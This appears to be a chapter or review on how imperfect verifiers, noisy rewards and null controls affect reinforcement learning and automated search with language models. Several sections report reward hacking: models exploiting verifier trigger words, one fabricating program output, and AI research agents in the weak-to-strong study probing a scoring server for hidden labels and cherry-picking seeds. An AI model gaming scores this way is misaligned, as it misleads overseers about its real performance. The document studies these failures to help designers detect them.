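Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier passes 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Then J is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, q is 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, and σ is 0.444. Correct answers get an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.27) / 0.444 = 1.42 and wrong ones get (0.2 − 0.27) / 0.444 = −0.16, for a gap of 1.58. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 1 / 0.3 = 3.33, so this one gives a little under half the full strength. Training still favours correct answers, even though two-thirds of the answers this verifier passes are wrong.

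Training therefore makes correct answers more common if J is above 0 and wrong answers more common if J is below 0. If J is 0, the verifier doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and the model drifts.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping unit-test verdicts at set rates. Each row after the first shows the average of five runs.

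| J | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results change direction where the formula predicts. Surprisingly, though, the model lost more at J = −0.1 than it gained with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues suspect that a worsening model writes longer answers, which hit the length limit and score zero even when they might have been correct, pushing J down further.

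At J = 0.3, passing wrong answers did more harm than failing correct ones. One reason is that it leaves a smaller advantage gap. With 12.8% of answers correct, the formula gives a gap of 0.68 for the verifier that passes 70% of wrong answers and 1.56 for the one that fails 70% of correct answers. The difference is smaller in groups of eight, which these runs used, because the stricter verifier leaves many groups without a single pass. Once most answers are correct, the formula predicts that failing correct answers does more harm.

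Rad and colleagues also predict that any verifier with J above 0 eventually leads to the same final accuracy, with a lower J only slowing learning. Their runs were too short to show this. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) find that random errors mostly slow learning but can lower the final accuracy, for instance when the number of steps is fixed or a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. They also cite a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

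To estimate J, a designer needs answers whose correctness is known. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the verifier in the worked case would have an estimated J of 0.70, give or take 0.10. A random sample of 200 answers would contain only about 20 correct ones, and the margin would grow to 0.14. Accuracy cannot replace J, because a verifier that rejects everything has a J of 0 but is 90% accurate when 10% of answers are correct.

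### Reading a noise sweep

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the amount of random error that training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, and evaluated it on 90 other problems. The score is the share of tests passed, with a penalty of −0.25 for an answer without a properly marked code block. For each prompt during training, they used a fixed probability to decide whether to flip every test result for the whole group of answers.

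| Chance of a flip | J | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 0.487 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 |

Flip rates up to 20% made little visible difference, though the confidence interval at 20% is consistent with a loss of 2 points. A flip multiplies every advantage in the group by −1, so at a 20% flip rate the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the original and keeps the same sign.

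The last row needs more careful interpretation because test results with a 50% error rate carry no information on average, yet the score rose from 0.487 to 0.599. In a second sweep, which set the two error rates separately, the cell with both at 50% reached 0.781, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. That is 71% of the improvement achieved with clean rewards, so a verifier that returns random results seems to have produced most of the gain.

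The penalty for missing code blocks explains how that is possible. Plesner and colleagues left the penalty intact when they corrupted the test results, so the model still scored higher when it finished its answers and marked its code properly. Before training, it often ran out of tokens mid-answer. Learning to finish avoids the penalty and also gives the tests a program to run.

The two sweeps also corrupted the results differently. At the 50% setting, the first inverted the results of half the groups. The second used one coin toss per group to decide whether passes became failures and another to decide whether failures became passes. This inverted a quarter of the groups. In half of all groups, every answer with code got the same score, so only the penalty separated the answers. That probably made formatting easier to learn. The 0.781 also comes from a single random seed, while the four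 runs behind 0.599 had a standard deviation of 0.11, so some of the difference may be luck.

A reward with several terms can therefore produce a large improvement even if its main term is useless. A designer should estimate J for each term separately and check what the untrained model gets wrong before attributing the gain to the verifier.

How errors are grouped also matters. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of results, the best score was 0.891 if they flipped whole groups and 0.864 if they flipped individual answers, over the same training period. Flipping one answer's results changes its rank within the group, while flipping the whole group's results either preserves all the comparisons or reverses them all. Most of the settings in this comparison had only one or two runs.

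They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges passed more than 90% of the results that should have passed. A real judge's errors are systematic, and a model can learn which answers trigger them.

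### Errors the search can find

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately introduced such errors. They trained language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a verifier that was always right except for one chosen flaw. In one run it passed any answer containing "Certainly", and in another any answer containing "python".

With "Certainly", the model mostly kept its correct reasoning and put the word at the front. It then got full marks whether or not the sum was right, so learning stalled at an accuracy of 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. With "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean verifier. The model wrote a Python program it couldn't run and made up the output, rather than simply inserting the word.

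The average J at the start doesn't reveal this. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain the trigger word. These always pass, but only 5% of them are correct. The other 99% pass only if they are correct, and 20% of them are. The verifier passes every correct answer and only about 1.2% of wrong ones, so J is 0.99. But answers with the trigger have an average advantage of 1.95, compared with −0.02 for the rest. Training therefore makes the model use the trigger more often, which lowers the share of correct answers and raises the share of wrong answers that pass, so J falls towards 0.

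Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier with more errors sometimes did less harm. Training plateaued when the verifier accepted answers close to the true value on either side, but collapsed when it accepted them on only one side, even though the one-sided verifier made fewer errors. Rejecting correct answers was mostly harmless, because the model learned to avoid whatever caused the rejections. For example, when the verifier rejected answers in one common mathematical format, the model stopped using that format and caught up with a model trained without verifier errors.

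To catch errors like "python", a designer can group the sampled answers by visible features, such as length, language, opening words or the use of code. For each feature, the designer can measure how often the model produces it, how often answers with it pass, and how often those answers are correct. If answers with a feature pass much more often than they are correct, that feature is a danger even if it appears in only 1% of answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage in the arithmetic experiments followed the product of a trigger's advantage and its initial frequency, and the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

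A sample can miss a trigger that the model finds only during training, so the designer should also try to fool the verifier directly. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to pass answers with a generic opening. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were "Thought Process:". In another study, half of the ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers, the simplest null candidate, which the judge accepted.

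J can also fall without any trigger, because better models make more convincing mistakes. One verifier in the review rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That study compared different models, and Gupta and Joshi found hardly any direct measurements that followed one model through training. They recommend reporting both of the verifier's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and plotting a trusted measure of correctness beside the reward. The evidence so far is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

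### Leaky tests for real programs

Planted errors show what can happen, but not how often it does with a real verifier's flaws. MBPP's own tests, about three per problem, are a real verifier that accepts some wrong programs, and the same ones every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared training on these tests with training on MBPP+, a larger set with about 105 tests per problem. Zhang fixed the main comparison and its success margin before running it.

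Zhang used each version to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems, for 400 steps, with five random seeds, then evaluated every model on held-out problems with the larger test set. The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower than the others in the evaluation. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, within the margin of 1.5. The gaps were similarly small for two other model families.

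The leak didn't grow either. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and on the problem with the most persistent leak, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. The effect was probably small because these mistakes had nothing in common that the model could learn to repeat on other problems, whereas "python" worked on every problem.

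Training sometimes favoured wrong programs. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every program that passed the leaky tests failed the larger set. In an analysis done after seeing the results, the models trained on leaky tests also improved 1.6 points less on the new problems whose own tests were leaky. Five problems accounted for most of that gap, and the gap didn't clearly recur in the other families. The study provides little evidence about larger models or much longer runs.

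Zhang could predict before training on which problems the tests would reward incorrect programs. For each problem, the untrained model wrote 16 programs, and Zhang calculated what share of those passing the original tests were false passes, meaning that they failed the larger set. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes during training. On the 77 problems that this audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 weakest sets of tests would remove about half of the false passes.

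The audit used 4,000 programs for the 250 problems, far fewer than a training run, but it also needed the larger test set. Finding no false passes on a hard problem is weak evidence that they are rare, because few programs pass at all. If only four of the 16 programs pass and none of them is a false pass, the true share of false passes among passing programs could still be as high as 60%.

### Traits that spread with the reward

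A model can learn something unintended even from a verifier that makes no errors. The Price equation applies to any trait that correlates with high scores, whether or not the trait is rewarded, and Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model. The model answered arithmetic questions with four options, and each prompt included someone's suggestion of one option. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of suggestions that were correct varied across training runs, from 10% to 90%.

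After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions had hardly any influence on models trained with no suggestions or with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time.

A rough calculation shows why the threshold falls between 25% and 50%. If suggestions are right 25% of the time, a model that guesses has a 25% chance of being correct whether or not it follows the suggestion, so following it earns no extra reward. If suggestions are right half the time, following them gives a 50% chance of being correct, while any other answer has about a 17% chance. Agreeing with the suggestion then correlates with reward, so training makes agreement more common.

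The designer might not notice from test scores that a model is following suggested answers instead of doing the arithmetic. If the suggestions are right 90% of the time, a model that always follows them scores 90% on similar questions. Soubki and colleagues tested for this by showing each of 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and counting how often changing the suggestion changed the answer. A useful measure of quality therefore includes cases where relying on the convenient trait gives the wrong answer.

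Their covariance matched the measured spread of the habit to within 0.033 by the end. But they calculated it from the model's probabilities before and after each update, so it can only explain changes that have already happened. Before training, a designer can only compute the covariance between a trait and the reward among the first candidates. In another of their experiments, with features of the model's internal activity, that correlation generally predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

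### The weak-to-strong experiment

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a search in which the candidates were training methods and the ones proposing them were AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the agents an open problem: how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

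gap recovered = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (result with true labels − weak model's result)

This is the normalized score again, with the weak teacher as the zero and a strong model trained on true labels as the ceiling.

Wen and colleagues chose the two models so that this score would be usable. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, which left a substantial gap to recover. The teacher did better than chance, so its labels contained some information. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas.

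The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap.

The evaluator clearly gave a usable signal, and the agents raised their scores, but some of their methods had nothing to do with weak supervision. On a task of checking mathematical answers, an agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On a task of checking programs, agents worked out which programs came from the same language model and which of those groups were more often correct. They also wrote tests and ran the programs. Wen and colleagues had balanced the correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty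 level to prevent shortcuts, but they did not predict any of these. Because of these shortcuts, they ran the main search on chat preferences and kept the other two tasks for checking the results.

The scoring server was another weakness because it held the true labels and scored every submission, with no limit on submissions. An agent could submit the same predictions twice with one answer changed and see from the higher score which label was correct. Agents did this for the five items they were least sure of. Some also tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. Capping submissions prevented such tricks only when the cap was very strict, at around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work.

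Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. It also reports that the best method, when applied to the other tasks, recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, about double what people had achieved there. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the results worse in programming.

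The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. According to the technical report, this method had recovered 0.78 of the gap on chat, so the trial doesn't test the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that asking for a single letter, A or B, was too crude a way to extract the strong model's preferences.

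The score did point towards better methods, since the best one also worked on tasks the agents hadn't optimized for, but the improvement carried over less than the score of 0.97 suggested. An ordinary test on unfamiliar questions would not have revealed the shortcuts, because the methods that used them also did well on mathematics questions from a different source and on harder programming questions from the same collection. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

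### Separating the score that guides from the measure that certifies

In the weak-to-strong experiment, the agents used the same number to guide their search that the researchers used to judge how well the agents had done. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues for using a separate measure for each purpose. The proposal is modeled on fuzz testing, in which a program generates millions of strange inputs to find bugs in software. Few inputs cause a crash, so the fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new parts of the code. Code coverage guides the search, but only a crash or a failed safety check counts as finding a bug.

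He and colleagues want a guiding score to take little compute, give useful information about every candidate, correlate with real progress, and remain reliable when a search optimizes it. The measure that certifies the results can be slow and can reject nearly every candidate. It should use evidence the search had no access to and return only pass or fail, since a precise score could become something to optimize, as it did on Anthropic's server.

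Keeping the test separate from the search requires more data. Confirming a 3-point improvement between two candidates whose results differ on 20% of the items takes about 1,740 items, and the search can't learn from any of them. The search will also sometimes pick the wrong candidate because it can't see the test scores. On MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions, agents choose their final entry by a score they compute themselves. In an analysis cited by He and colleagues, choosing the entry with the best hidden test score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that difference is luck, and the rest comes from keeping the test hidden.

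A certifying measure keeps the designer from announcing a false success, but it can't fix a bad guiding score, and the search has still used up its budget. Letting the trusted measure guide some of the steps can help, though it then has to be run more often. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments, training that would have plateaued was only delayed when a perfect verifier was used on every tenth step, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger.

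The certifying measure also makes errors, and they need to differ from those of the guiding score. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, models trained against a reasoning judge learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to check them. Zhang's larger test set had the opposite fault of failing programs that may have been correct. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed it in the main experiment and confirmed only 48% as wrong. Many of the rest had failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

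## Running short searches against null controls

Unlike the earlier checks, this one runs the planned search, in a short pilot alongside null searches. Null searches are control runs with the same budget, but the score doesn't determine what they build on. If the controls improve as much as the pilot, something other than the score is producing the improvement.

Suppose a language model rewrites spelling program B 200 times, always starting from the highest-scoring version so far, and the score rises from 20 to 40. Selecting by score may have caused the rise, but a capable model might also reach 40 by writing 200 separate programs, or by repeatedly rewriting versions chosen without regard to score.

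| Control | What changes | What a tie with the full search suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The model writes every candidate independently, and the designer keeps the top scorer | Building on earlier candidates added nothing |
| Random selection | The search builds on earlier candidates picked at random | Choosing by score added nothing |
| Random or shuffled rewards | Training uses rewards unrelated to the answers | The information in the reward added nothing |

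Shuffled rewards usually make a closer control than random ones. Shuffling the real rewards among the answers to a prompt keeps the number of passes the same and removes only the link between answer and reward. If a coin toss instead decides the reward of each answer in a GRPO group of 16, nearly every group contains both passes and failures, even when all the answers are wrong. The control then updates the model on prompts where the real run would do nothing.

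The controls need the same prompts and budget as the search. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in all three runs with its default prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three runs with a plain prompt. If only the search gets the hints, a comparison with random sampling partly measures the effect of the hints.

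Results also vary between random seeds, so one run of each kind isn't enough. With three runs of the search and three of a control, all three search runs will beat all three control runs by luck 5% of the time. With four of each, this falls to 1.4%, and with five to 0.4%. When the results overlap, the number of runs depends on the gap between the averages, measured in standard deviations between seeds. By the same convention as before (5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection), the numbers are:

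| Gap between search and control | Runs of each |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 6 |
| 1 standard deviation | 17 |
| Half a standard deviation | 64 |

### Choosing by score or at random

The earlier comparison between top scorers and randomly chosen candidates needs no control runs at all. If the designer measures the quality of every candidate, the average shows what a random pick would get. Dividing the top scorer's lead over that average by the best candidate's lead gives a direct measure of usable signal:

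share of possible gain = (quality of top scorer − average quality) / (best quality − average quality)

A share of 1 means the evaluator picks the best candidate, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative share means it does worse than chance. A single set of candidates gives a very rough figure, so the designer should average the numerator and denominator separately over many sets before dividing.

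If scores and quality are normally distributed, the expected share equals the correlation between them. The share can be much lower when the score is inaccurate near the top. In the earlier example of a judge that favoured programs making many changes, its ratings of eight programs had a 0.80 correlation with quality. The programs' average quality was 27.75, the top-rated program's was 31 and the best program's was 41, so the share is 3.25 / 13.25, or about 25%.

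Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a large scale in *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. An agent can test its work on the cases it receives, but hidden cases decide the final score. Fourteen models each attempted every task eight times. On 21 of the tasks, the researchers also scored each finished attempt on the provided cases and called the result its development score.

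Choosing the attempt with the best development score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random choice (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 7.6). A perfect choice would have raised it by about 12.3 points, so choosing by development score achieved 52% of the possible gain.

| Domain | Tasks | Gain over a random choice | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical engineering | 5 | 10.4 | 71% |
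| Machine learning | 5 | 6.9 | 71% |
| Scientific computing | 3 | 2.9 | 48% |
| Software engineering | 8 | 4.9 | 34% |

Software had the lowest share partly because one attempt in seven passed every development check but scored zero on the hidden cases. On a task that involved detecting faults in machine bearings, every attempt had a perfect development score, so the scores could not be used to rank them.

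Scores that are far too high can still be used to select good candidates, as long as every candidate is overrated equally. Development scores averaged 18 points higher than hidden scores, but across the 21 tasks, selecting on development scores tended to achieve a smaller share of the possible gain when those scores overstated performance more (rank correlation −0.81).

The share also depended on which model produced the candidates. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fitted its work closely to the provided cases, and its development scores exceeded its hidden ones by 35 points. On three tasks of reconstructing mechanical parts, its attempt with the best development score did no better than a randomly chosen one, although selecting by development score still worked well on those tasks for the models overall. As with the earlier checks, the candidates should therefore come from the model that will run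 the search. Even then, the share describes a single round of selection, and a search that selects thousands of times has many more chances to find the evaluator's errors.

Selection can also work and still be a worse use of the budget than a longer run. On five tasks, Cole and colleagues gave two models either one full-length run or two half-length runs, keeping the one with the better development score. A single half-length run scored 9.7 points less than a full-length one. Choosing between two recovered 4.0 of those points, almost two-thirds of the 6.3 that a perfect choice would have recovered, but this still left the result 5.7 points below a full-length run.

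For the same reason, a short pilot can favour the wrong search method. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points with up to an eighth of the full time limit, but Fable led by 10 points at the full limit.

### When random sampling does as well

Gideoni and colleagues compared evolutionary systems with two simple methods. In independent sampling, a language model writes many programs from the same prompt. In conditioned sampling, it writes a batch, then sees a random subset of the programs that ran without an error and writes another batch. Neither method uses the scores until the end, when the researchers keep the highest-scoring program.

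| Domain | Budget | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling did as well or better | Conditioned sampling did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 problems | 6 of 9 |
| Kaggle competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Optimization heuristics | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

In a fourth domain, the systems designed "scaffolds", programs that call a language model several times to answer a competition mathematics question. Independent sampling tied with ShinkaEvolve, as a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run of the scaffold from independent sampling.

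In the mathematical problems, the score is the bound the researchers want, and a program can calculate it precisely, so a tie like this can't mean that the score contains no information. On one of these problems, an "uncertainty inequality", all three methods reached a bound of 0.3521, where lower is better. The search space had limited all three, which reached 0.3482 after the researchers reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions.

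On another problem, the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the three methods found arrangements of 402, 438 and 438 spheres with a $20 budget. AlphaEvolve had found 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so the three methods had plenty of room to improve. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of its wins and losses may be luck.

With the scaffolds, the problem was the evaluator. Each search scored its candidates by running them three times on a small set of questions, and the top scorers won mostly by luck. Their accuracy fell by more than 10 points on a new set, compared with about 5 points for a hand-written scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. All the automatically designed scaffolds did worse than this vote. Changing only the evaluation of the independently sampled scaffolds, so that the most promising ones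 were scored more often before the final choice, produced a scaffold that beat all the earlier ones and roughly matched a vote among ten answers.

A designer can tell these cases apart by comparing the top scorer with a random pick from the same sample, using the held-out measure.

| Search against random sampling | Top scorer against a random pick | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Top scorer is better | The evaluator works, and the search method, budget or search space is the limit |
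| Tie | Tie, although the candidates differ in quality | The evaluator can't identify the better candidates |
| Tie | Tie, and the candidates are equally good | There is nothing to select |
| Search is better | Tie | Rewriting helps, whatever the search selects |

The last case may apply in part to the Kaggle competitions. Conditioned sampling did much better than independent sampling there, even though it chose the earlier programs without looking at their scores. But conditioned sampling differs from AIDE in many ways besides selection, so its success doesn't show that selecting by score is useless. A clean test would choose parents at random and keep the rest of the search system the same.

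### A genetic search that won on the score

A search can also easily beat random sampling and still produce nothing useful. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for codes that protect quantum information from errors. A good code stores many logical qubits, the units of protected information, and has a high distance, the smallest number of errors that can corrupt the information undetected. Codes with more logical qubits tend to have a lower distance.

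In the main searches, language models edited programs that generate codes. To compare methods, the researchers scored each one by adding up the highest number of logical qubits it found at each of eight code sizes. This score does not account for distance.

| Method | Evaluations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 8,000 | 172 |
| Random sampling | 80,000 | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm editing codes | 80,000 | 703 |
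| Genetic algorithm editing programs | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Language models editing programs | 15,690 | 464 |
| Language models editing programs, larger population | 49,699 | 704 |

The score can guide a search. Taking ten times as many random samples raised it by a factor of only 1.7, while a genetic algorithm with far fewer evaluations reached more than three times the larger random sample's score. The genetic algorithm averaged 1,037 over five seeds with a standard deviation of 22, so luck doesn't explain its lead.

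But the codes it converged on had a distance of at most 2, which is too low to correct even one error. The language models scored lower but found codes with distances of up to 12. So the designer has to compare the search and its controls on the held-out measure as well as on the score.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether language models are better than genetic algorithms. The genetic algorithm received no information about distance, while the language models' searches used an estimate of it, and the budgets were unequal. The estimate was also poor, exceeding the true distance by up to 12 times. The two language-model rows show how much the search settings can matter, since both searches used the same models but the second had ten times the population and twice as many iterations.

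### Training on random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics language model, with rewards unrelated to its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points. When correct answers were rewarded, it rose by 29.1 points. The control suggests that rewarding correct answers added only 7.7 points, though someone who only compared the model before and after training would have credited those rewards with the whole gain.

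Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. In an earlier example, a penalty for badly formatted answers explained much of the improvement that occurred even though the test results were useless. A purely random reward has no such penalty, and in GRPO it gives every answer an expected advantage of zero. Researchers disagree about what turns these random updates into a consistent improvement.

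GRPO's clipping limits how much a token's probability can change in one update, typically to 20%. A probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Shao and colleagues proposed that this limit favours whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning in the style of code.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this by turning clipping off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times larger than clipping's correction. That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, because a small, consistent bias can build up over many updates while random pushes largely cancel out.

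**Contamination.** The model may have seen the test problems before, in which case training makes it better at recalling the answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Yan, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026) looked for signs of recall inside the model. As Qwen trained on deliberately wrong rewards, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to it, while the full text of problems and answers became less predictable. For Llama, both became less predictable. The researchers could also raise or lower Qwen's accuracy on leaked problems by strengthening or weakening certain groups of neurons. Accuracy on LiveMathBench, their leak-free control, rose slightly, and the same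 questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers attribute this small gain to better formatting and to skills the model already had.

**Model strength.** Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right, because it produces fewer wrong answers to reinforce. When they trained on hard competition problems, two stronger models improved, including a version of Llama trained on another model's reasoning, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress. A smaller Qwen-Math model, whose training data may also have included the test, gained less than the larger one, so contamination alone doesn't seem enough to explain the gains. The Llama result is weaker evidence against contamination, because they report signs of it in both that model's base and its teacher.

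Their theory also explains less than it might appear to. If n of G answers are correct, the expected damage is

n(G − n) / G

With 16 answers, this is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when either two or 14 are. In every case it equals the advantage that true rewards would have given the correct answers, so random rewards leave correct answers with no expected advantage, however strong the model is. The formula helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

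**The learner and the input.** Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly after it began training on more carefully selected material. Each version generated a set of answers, and both then trained on each set with identical random rewards.

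| Who wrote the answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from either set. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same rewards, so answer quality can't explain the difference. The difference must come from what the model had already learned.

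In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% when the whole prompt was random. The instruction alone was apparently enough to bring out behaviour that random updates could strengthen.

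These results make it unlikely that memorized answers explain every gain, but memorization may still explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. Different models may improve for different reasons. Mao and colleagues leave open whether their models began to combine existing skills or just learned a more reliable way to write out answers.

A designer can use the control without settling the dispute, but has to run it on the actual model. At the end of OLMo-2's general training, true rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3, so nearly all the gain came from the evaluator. Soon after the next stage of training began, random rewards alone raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points. That was the largest gain among the twelve versions tested from that stage, and the worst result was an average loss of 11.8 points.

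The seeds varied just as much. Of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average, four ended with accuracies between 59% and 77.5%, so the other four averaged close to the starting accuracy of 13.5%. A designer who ran the control once would have had an even chance of missing the effect. Reporting only the best seed would overstate the effect, since one run in a group of 16 reached 80% although the group's average gain was only 4.5 points. Choosing the best seed also requires the correct answers that the control was supposed to withhold.

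### Prompt optimizers that gained nothing

For prompt optimization, the simplest control is the original prompt. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, scored it alongside the optimized prompts, on the same items and the same day. They tested four kinds of optimizer, which either rewrote prompts freely or changed fixed components.

None of the optimizers gave the reasoning model qwen3.8-flash a significant gain in accuracy. On a financial analysis task, GEPA gained 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was well within the noise, since repeated scores of the original prompt varied by about 0.007 on the same day. Between days, those scores drifted by 0.028, even at temperature 0. Comparing a new prompt with a baseline scored on a different day could therefore show a gain more than ten times as large as GEPA's, caused entirely by the drift.

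The same control also showed that one optimizer made the prompt worse on the financial task. This optimizer first rewrote the prompt according to rules about the model's supposed strengths and weaknesses, then searched from there. It averaged 0.31, while the original prompt scored 0.67, and several runs fell to about 0.13. Searches that started from the original prompt stayed close to its score in all 12 runs.

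You can't tell from a null gain alone what caused it. The model had already solved all 60 problems from two years of AIME, so it had no room to improve. When Yang and Li limited its answers to 150 tokens, every method scored at the bottom of the scale, because no prompt could make up for answers that were cut off. On difficult expert questions, the optimizer learned some rules of the subject, but the model didn't solve more of the test questions. They conclude that prompts can fix problems with format and instructions but can't supply missing knowledge.

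Their tests could miss small gains. They used 190 items from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. If two prompts gave different results on 10% of those items, the test would reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. The weaker models that Mitra and Mahmud tested gained an average of 5.2 points from optimized prompts, so the test could miss an effect of that size.

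The one clear exception was the financial task, where GEPA improved GPT-6's score by a reported 0.14, although the two scores Yang and Li give, 0.704 and 0.891, differ by 0.19. They attribute about a quarter of the 0.14 to GEPA working out the scoring rules from its failures and writing them into the prompt, and the rest to better instructions. The paired baseline showed that the score had really risen, but they had to read the prompt to see why.

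The comparison also depends on both prompts reaching the same model. During outages, one commercial service silently sent requests to a different model. Yang and Li recorded the model name returned with every call and excluded the results they couldn't verify, including several of the GPT-6 searches.

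## Deciding whether the signal is adequate

After the checks, the designer must decide whether the results are good enough to start the search. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study, used fixed rules for part of this decision. It covered ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). For each behaviour, five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods. Each method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train a small language model.

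The score was based on three to five public benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method had to raise the model's score on every benchmark to get an overall score above zero.

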